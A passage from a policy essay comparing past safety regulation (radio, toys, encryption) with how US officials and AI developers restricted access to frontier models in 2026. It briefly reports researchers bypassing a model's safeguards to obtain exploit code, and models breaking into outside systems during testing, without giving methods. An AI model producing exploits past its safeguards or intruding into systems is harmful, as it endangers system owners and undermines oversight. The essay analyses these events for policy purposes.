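The act also made people at sea safer. It required stations to stop transmitting when they heard a distress call, and it made false distress signals a crime. After the Titanic sank, other operators' chatter had made it hard for the rescue ship Carpathia to communicate with the shore. But the worst radio failure that night occurred when a ship less than 20 miles away missed the Titanic's distress call because its only radio operator had gone off duty, which had nothing to do with amateurs. A separate law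 from July 1912, described in Early Radio History, addressed that problem more directly by requiring ships to carry at least two operators and listen continuously.

Amateurs later discovered that short wavelengths were extremely useful. According to W2PA, by 1924 they had used special government permits to hold two-way conversations across the Atlantic on wavelengths below 150 meters. Congress deserves no credit for this, since it was a lucky result of the experts' mistake.

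### Lead in toys

Public fear led much more directly to the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 than to the Radio Act. In 2007, Mattel recalled more than two million toys in six recalls, and several dozen other companies issued recalls too. Claims Journal's *Large Toy Maker Mattel Exempt from U.S. Third-Party Safety Test* (2009) describes how frightened parents pressured Congress, which passed the act almost unanimously. Adler, a member of the commission that enforces the law, wrote in 2011 that Congress had acted with the recalls "fresh in mind." The act tightened the limits on lead and required companies to have children's products tested by outside laboratories before selling them.

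Testing could cost hundreds or thousands of dollars for each product. If a test costs $1,000, someone who makes 200 wooden trains has to recover $5 on each one, while a company that makes a million has to recover a tenth of a cent on each. Many small workshops had never had a recall, and some of them formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to ask for relief.

Mattel got relief sooner. The law contained an exception for "firewalled" laboratories, which a manufacturer owns but can show are protected from its influence. Mattel lobbied for this exception and in 2009 became the first company to use it, when the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) approved seven of its laboratories. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that the CPSC later voted unanimously to approve two more, even as smaller companies struggled to pay for tests. In Compliance, a trade magazine, counted 11 firewalled laboratories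 in total, nine of them Mattel's.

Mattel's toys still had to pass the same tests, and the CPSC found that Mattel's laboratories would protect children at least as well as outside ones. Other companies could also apply to use their own laboratories, but only those large enough to run one could benefit. Mattel, which benefited most, had helped cause the alarm. This is a clear example of a large firm getting favorable treatment under a safety law, but it doesn't prove regulatory capture, because nobody has shown that the public was less safe as a result.

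Small firms had to wait longer for a permanent exception. The CPSC postponed some testing requirements, and in August 2011 Congress passed an amendment that exempted companies with annual sales of no more than $1 million from many outside tests, as long as they made no more than 7,500 units of the product in a year. Their products still had to meet the safety limits and still needed outside tests for some of the most serious hazards, including lead paint.

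The CPSC also offered small businesses more guidance. In CPSC's *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations*, commenters said the agency's efforts had reduced their testing burden, but some still wanted more exemptions. Testing also became easier to find: the CPSC had recognized nearly 250 independent laboratories when it approved Mattel's last two, and CPSC's *Initial Testing* now puts the number at more than 600.

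The safety benefit was probably large. By the agency's count, 19 of its 172 toy recalls in the 2008 fiscal year involved too much lead. In 2013 there were 31 toy recalls, and none involved lead. Even without the law, companies had good reason to be more careful after the scandal, so the drop can't all be credited to the law. But lead can permanently damage a child's brain, and a rule that prevents much of that harm may be worth having even if Mattel gains an advantage from it. The 2011 amendment suggests that Congress could have spared small workshops much of the expense from the start.

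### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, American officials feared that criminals, terrorists and foreign governments would use it to hide from wiretaps. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a license to export it. Companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were short, usually no more than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try.

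In 1993, the Clinton administration also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government keep copies of the keys. Adoption was voluntary, but officials hoped that government purchases would make the chip a standard. In a Time/CNN poll in March 1994, 80% of respondents opposed the chip after hearing what it was. The fear that drove these restrictions was mostly fear among police and intelligence agencies, so this is not a case of public fear leading to restrictions.

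The export rules were hard on individuals. Phil Zimmermann, who had released a free encryption program called PGP, spent about three years under criminal investigation after copies spread abroad. The government dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued after officials told him he needed a license to publish his encryption code. Large companies could hire export lawyers, and banks had their own exceptions. From 1997, companies could export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover keys.

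But large companies also lost a lot from the controls. Foreign customers didn't want deliberately weakened software, and American companies often had to maintain a separate version for them. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Microsoft, Netscape and many other companies therefore joined civil liberties groups, cryptographers and members of both parties in Congress to oppose the rules. In Yandle's terms, the bootleggers and the Baptists both supported wider access. The police and intelligence agencies had strong security arguments, but few companies stood to make money from the restrictions.

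Technical evidence helped the opponents. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a way to use the Clipper chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. A French student broke a 40-bit key in 1995 using spare computers. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. These demonstrations showed that the permitted encryption couldn't protect online banking or shopping. In 1999, a federal appeals panel also ruled for Bernstein on free speech grounds, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

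In January 2000, the US government dropped most of its export controls on encryption. Companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, and anyone could publish open-source encryption code online after notifying the government. The change benefited individual programmers as well as companies like Microsoft.

The controls may have helped intelligence agencies read foreign messages for several years, but the evidence is secret, so outsiders can't judge how useful this was. Relaxing them made investigations harder, because police now encounter messages and devices they can't read. But the weak encryption also caused harm long after the rules changed. In 2015, researchers found attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys, which by then were easy to break.

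### Why the outcomes differed

| | Radio, 1912 | Toys, 2008 | Encryption, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted restrictions most | The Navy | Worried parents | Police and intelligence agencies |
| What large companies wanted | Mostly weaker rules, but tighter limits on amateurs | A cheaper way to comply | Far fewer controls |
| What small actors got | Wavelengths that seemed useless | Partial relief after three years | Freedom to publish code |
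| What the government got | Reserved wavelengths and no licenses | Power to require testing | Restrictions that it later gave up |

Small actors did best when large companies needed the same thing they did. Zimmermann and Microsoft both wanted to be able to export strong encryption. But Mattel could solve its problem with its own laboratories, which left the small toy makers to fight for a solution of their own. Amateur radio operators competed with the Navy and commercial companies for the same wavelengths.

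It also matters whether the agency that wants a rule would benefit from it. The Navy wanted wavelengths for its own stations, while the CPSC did not sell the toys it regulated. An agency seeking AI rules could be in either position. A civilian testing body mainly needs access to a model to examine it, but a military or intelligence agency might want to use the model and keep it from others.

An exemption for small actors works best when they can cause only a small part of the harm. A workshop that sells 200 unsafe toy trains endangers far fewer children than Mattel could. But one radio amateur with a powerful transmitter could drown out a distress call. An open-weight AI model is more like the transmitter, since a small company can publish one that millions of people download. Exempting small companies from an AI law is therefore more dangerous than exempting small toy makers, at least if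 their models are as capable as those of large companies.

Like encryption, AI is software that people can copy across borders, and foreign products weaken American restrictions on both. But encryption is mainly defensive, while the same AI model can both find a flaw and exploit it. The encryption controls reduced sales at most large software companies, whereas large AI companies are divided over open weights. Advocates of wide access to AI therefore can't count on support from nearly the whole industry, as encryption advocates could.

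The toy law relied on a kind of test that AI regulators don't yet have. One laboratory can measure the lead in a toy, and another can check the result. Nobody can measure the danger of an AI model nearly as precisely, so it would be much harder to tell whether a developer's own testers were protecting the public or the company.

The main American AI laws apply only above high thresholds, a protection that small toy makers lacked in 2008. These thresholds spare startups most direct costs, but the GDPR shows that startups may still lose cautious customers. A hospital that might be liable for harm caused by its AI supplier may choose Google over a startup even when the startup's product is just as safe.

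## Who was allowed to use the strongest models in 2026?

In 2026, governments and large organizations repeatedly got the strongest AI models before the public did. Sometimes the developer chose to hold its model back, and sometimes the Trump administration ordered or asked it to, but no AI safety law required this.

| Period in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | What limited access |
|---|---|---|---|
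| From April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations, later about 200 | Anthropic's decision |
| June 9 to 12 | Claude Fable 5 | The public | Built-in safeguards only |
| June 12 to July 1 | Claude Fable 5 | No customers | Export controls |
| June 12 to 26 | Claude Mythos 5 | No customers | Export controls |
| June 26 to 30 | Claude Mythos 5 | More than 100 US institutions | Government approval |
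| June 26 to July 9 | GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies | Government request |
| December | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organizations | Anthropic's verification programs |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | The public | Built-in safeguards only |

### Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it didn't plan to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The flaw let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

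Anthropic gave the model to organizations that could repair such flaws. Its 11 launch partners included Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase, the security company CrowdStrike and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply for access.

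The security case for this form of staged access was strong. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, it also protects every small business that uses Windows. But choosing partners by how many people depend on their software favors big companies almost by definition.

On June 2, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A town's water utility or a 12-person software company would be unlikely to meet that standard. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools for cyberdefense. The project's roughly 200 partners were at most 0.1% of that number.

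Altman had dismissed Anthropic's restricted release as "fear-based marketing." Days later, on May 7, OpenAI released its own GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted security teams, according to Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site that summarizes other outlets' reports. Anthropic's warnings may well have helped its reputation, but it also gave up two months of selling its best model to the public.

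### The executive order of June 2

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly because several technology executives objected. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that he signed a narrower version on June 2. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The industry seems to have used its influence to weaken government review.

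The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models," using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government early access and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model next, before the public does.

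This arrangement makes sense for security because officials can repair government systems and warn power grid operators before attackers get similar tools. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it might want to use the models it reviews, just as the US Navy wanted radio wavelengths for its own use in 1912.

The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to help some smaller organizations, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. This is unusual, since the rest of the year's record mostly concerns large organizations. But it doesn't help a startup that wants to build products with the strongest models.

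One clause of the order says that nothing in its section on model releases authorizes mandatory licensing. That clause doesn't prohibit licensing under other legal powers, although a White House official later said that the order bars any licensing requirement. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Fable 5 goes offline

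On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, went to the public. An Anthropic manager said in a Reuters story that if a college student asked Fable 5 to help find security flaws in a piece of software, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026).

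The public had access to Fable 5 for three days. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and a second model for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality right away, so it cut off every customer, including Americans.

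The directive's legal basis was export control law, not a law about AI safety. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the firm advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

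Such checks would be a nuisance for everyone and a serious problem for some. A three-person startup with one Canadian engineer would have to stop her from using the model or do without it entirely. An individual might have to show a passport to use a chatbot. The checks would also be a poor safeguard, since they would let in an American criminal but block a French hospital trying to repair its own software.

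The directive came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The security case for acting was that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so if the safeguards could fail completely, anyone with a subscription might get hacking abilities that two months earlier Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release.

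Anthropic replied that the Amazon method hadn't exposed those abilities. It repeated the work with other models, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same attack code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. If that's right, withdrawing Fable 5 reduced the risk by almost nothing. Anthropic wanted its product back, but the directive hadn't explained the national security concern in any detail, so outsiders had little from the government to compare with the company's account.

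Anthropic also objected to the precedent. It didn't think a narrow weakness justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people," and said the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Several of the bills before Congress would create such a process.

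The directive left Anthropic's older models alone. Glasswing partners therefore apparently kept Mythos Preview, while the public went back to weaker models.

### How the models came back

Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that on June 26 the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The less restricted version therefore returned first, to a selected group, while the safer public version was still offline. This makes sense if officials trusted those institutions more than they trusted the safeguards. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

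The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export license because it had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

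Anthropic had also added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter mistakenly flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement left users with a slightly less useful model. Anthropic said that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If CAISI already thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the entire model had to go offline.

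Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, dedicated teams for joint research and a significant amount of computing power. Some of this would be difficult for a small company to match. A startup with 40 employees, for example, couldn't spare a team for joint research. If companies usually have to make such offers to release a model smoothly, the offers will act as a barrier to entry, even though no law requires them.

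### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a similar restriction on GPT-5.6. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release the model only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

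OpenAI agreed, and began a preview the next day with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government had approved these companies. Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer," according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's public statement said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

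The security case resembled Anthropic's reason for limiting Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking test while producing about a third as much text. But Sol didn't build a complete working attack on its own in OpenAI's tests against the Firefox and Chromium browsers. OpenAI also held back two less powerful versions, including Luna, a fast model that costs a fifth as much as Sol. It reported that Luna's hacking abilities had improved too, but small firms that just wanted a cheaper model for ordinary work also had to wait.

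OpenAI argued that this kind of process shouldn't become permanent, because it kept the best tools from users, developers, defenders and partners abroad. It went along because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 9, all three versions became publicly available, 13 days after the preview began.

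Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributed the release to a green light from the administration. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release models. The official is probably right about the law, but OpenAI had just seen the government take its main competitor's best models off the market, so it had a strong reason to cooperate.

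The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argued in a June 26 post that the supposedly voluntary order had created an involuntary licensing system (*What Should Be Done*, 2026). Lee (2026) reached the same conclusion in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, as did the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

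### Unpublished rules

In July, the government's role expanded to the companies' own partner programs. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, summarized a CNBC report that partners in both Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak, now needed government approval. CNBC cited two unnamed people, and the White House said participation was voluntary.

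On August 4, officials discussed the new review framework with AI companies at the White House. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. The burden fell on the largest closed developers and spared companies that publish their models' weights, which is close to the opposite of what critics of safety rules predict.

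Ramkumar also reported that industry executives thought skipping the voluntary review would be risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem. But the August framework improved on the June restrictions by giving companies at least some idea in advance of what the government wanted.

Other companies knew much less. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, said that more than ten companies attended the meeting and that the government would share the details only with them. Five Democratic senators had asked the White House to explain its standards for judging models and its reasons for acting against Anthropic. The framework was still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner,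 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The secrecy gives incumbents an advantage. Google has seen the rules and can plan a release around them, but a startup preparing its first very capable closed model might not know what the rules are or how long a review takes, and investors dislike that uncertainty. The June order lets any developer ask the government whether its model is covered, which would reduce the problem if officials answered quickly. Publishing everything except the classified tests would reduce it further, with very little harm to security.

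### What is still restricted

By December, the public could use most of what the strongest models offered. Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable, the public version, scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, while Mythos, the restricted version, scored 75.3%. Someone who uses AI to write software or analyze data therefore loses little by not having Mythos. The difference matters mainly in cybersecurity and some biology, where Fable's safeguards block or limit its answers.

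Security teams can apply for fewer restrictions through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded to three levels of access in October. Life scientists have a separate program. Both programs are much more open than Glasswing was in April, because applicants don't need to have software that 100 million people depend on. Prices have also fallen. After the free credits, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output, while Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40.

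The programs still suit organizations better than individuals. Anthropic says the cyber program is for "qualifying security professionals," but describes Mythos 5.2 itself as available to "vetted organizations." An established security company can easily show what it does and who its clients are. A self-taught researcher who looks for flaws in her spare time may be just as skilled but have only her past discoveries to show a reviewer. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety, which could be awkward for a small consultancy that has promised its clients confidentiality. Some cyber program customers already have an exemption from this retention and can keep it.

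Some vetting is hard to avoid if a model would be dangerous when misused, because a criminal would also claim to be a security researcher. A good program would tell rejected applicants why they were rejected and let them appeal. It would also accept evidence that an individual can supply, such as a record of responsibly reported security flaws.

OpenAI limits ordinary users' access to its strongest chat models mostly by price. According to an OpenAI help page, a $200 subscription includes 200 messages a week to GPT-6 Pro, and subscribers to the cheap Go plan get GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Sol for harder questions. These limits exclude many more people than the vetting programs do, and they have nothing to do with safety rules.

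People outside the United States can also use the public models, but the events in June showed how quickly they could lose access. The directive singled them out by nationality, and the first institutions to get Mythos 5 back were American. A European company that builds its product on Claude has no vote in American elections and little influence over the Commerce Department. Its best protection may be to keep an open-weight model ready as a backup, even one that is a few months behind.

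### The White House Accord

On September 29, after several companies had disclosed that their models broke into outside systems, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four things it asks of developers of frontier models:

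- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the whole system

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The two-page document set no deadlines, but at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for the board committee to meet by then. But the companies have set no deadline for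 the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The accord is easy to justify on security grounds, because many of the break-ins happened during testing and better internal controls could have prevented some of them. It also doesn't restrict who can use a model. Its main weakness is that a company can ignore it without breaking any law. It could also be difficult to apply to open-weight models, because Nvidia can monitor a model while training it but not after thousands of people have downloaded it.

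The accord places no obligations on small developers, but it doesn't guarantee them a part in shaping it either. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress did that, it would probably start from standards that six very large companies had written for themselves. An independent board committee is routine for Google, but might be hard to form for a startup whose board consists of two founders and an investor. Such standards could disadvantage small developers even if the companies acted in good faith. Inviting a few small developers to the meetings now would be the easiest way to prevent this, and a size threshold could help later.

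The task force may have its own conflict of interest, because its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, and his agencies have uses for the most capable models. A civilian chair without those interests would make it easier to believe that the government was restricting models only because they were dangerous.

### Who gained and who paid

The American government gained the most from these events. It got early access to new models and a say in who else could use them, without Congress passing any law. Large companies also gained, as customers. Apple, JPMorganChase and the other Glasswing partners could use a tool their smaller competitors didn't have to look for flaws in their software.

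The companies that made the models mostly lost in June, so if they were using fear of AI to get favorable treatment, the strategy backfired. Anthropic couldn't sell Fable 5 for 19 days, starting just after its launch, and customers could have moved to OpenAI, Google or a Chinese developer. OpenAI delayed the general sale of three products by 13 days. Both companies publicly objected to how the government had acted, and neither seems to have gained anything that would immediately make up for the lost sales.

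Anthropic and OpenAI may still benefit later, because they now know the officials who review models and what those officials worry about. A newcomer would have to start from scratch. This advantage could last much longer than the restrictions did, but it is a side effect of a process both companies complained about.

Public fear also explains little of what happened in June. The directive followed a technical report that most people had never heard of, and the White House limited GPT-5.6 over security concerns before the public had used it. The officials feared hackers and foreign governments, much as their predecessors did when they restricted encryption in the 1990s. Fable 5's users had no say in the decision, and when Anthropic apologized on June 12, it couldn't tell them when the model would be back.
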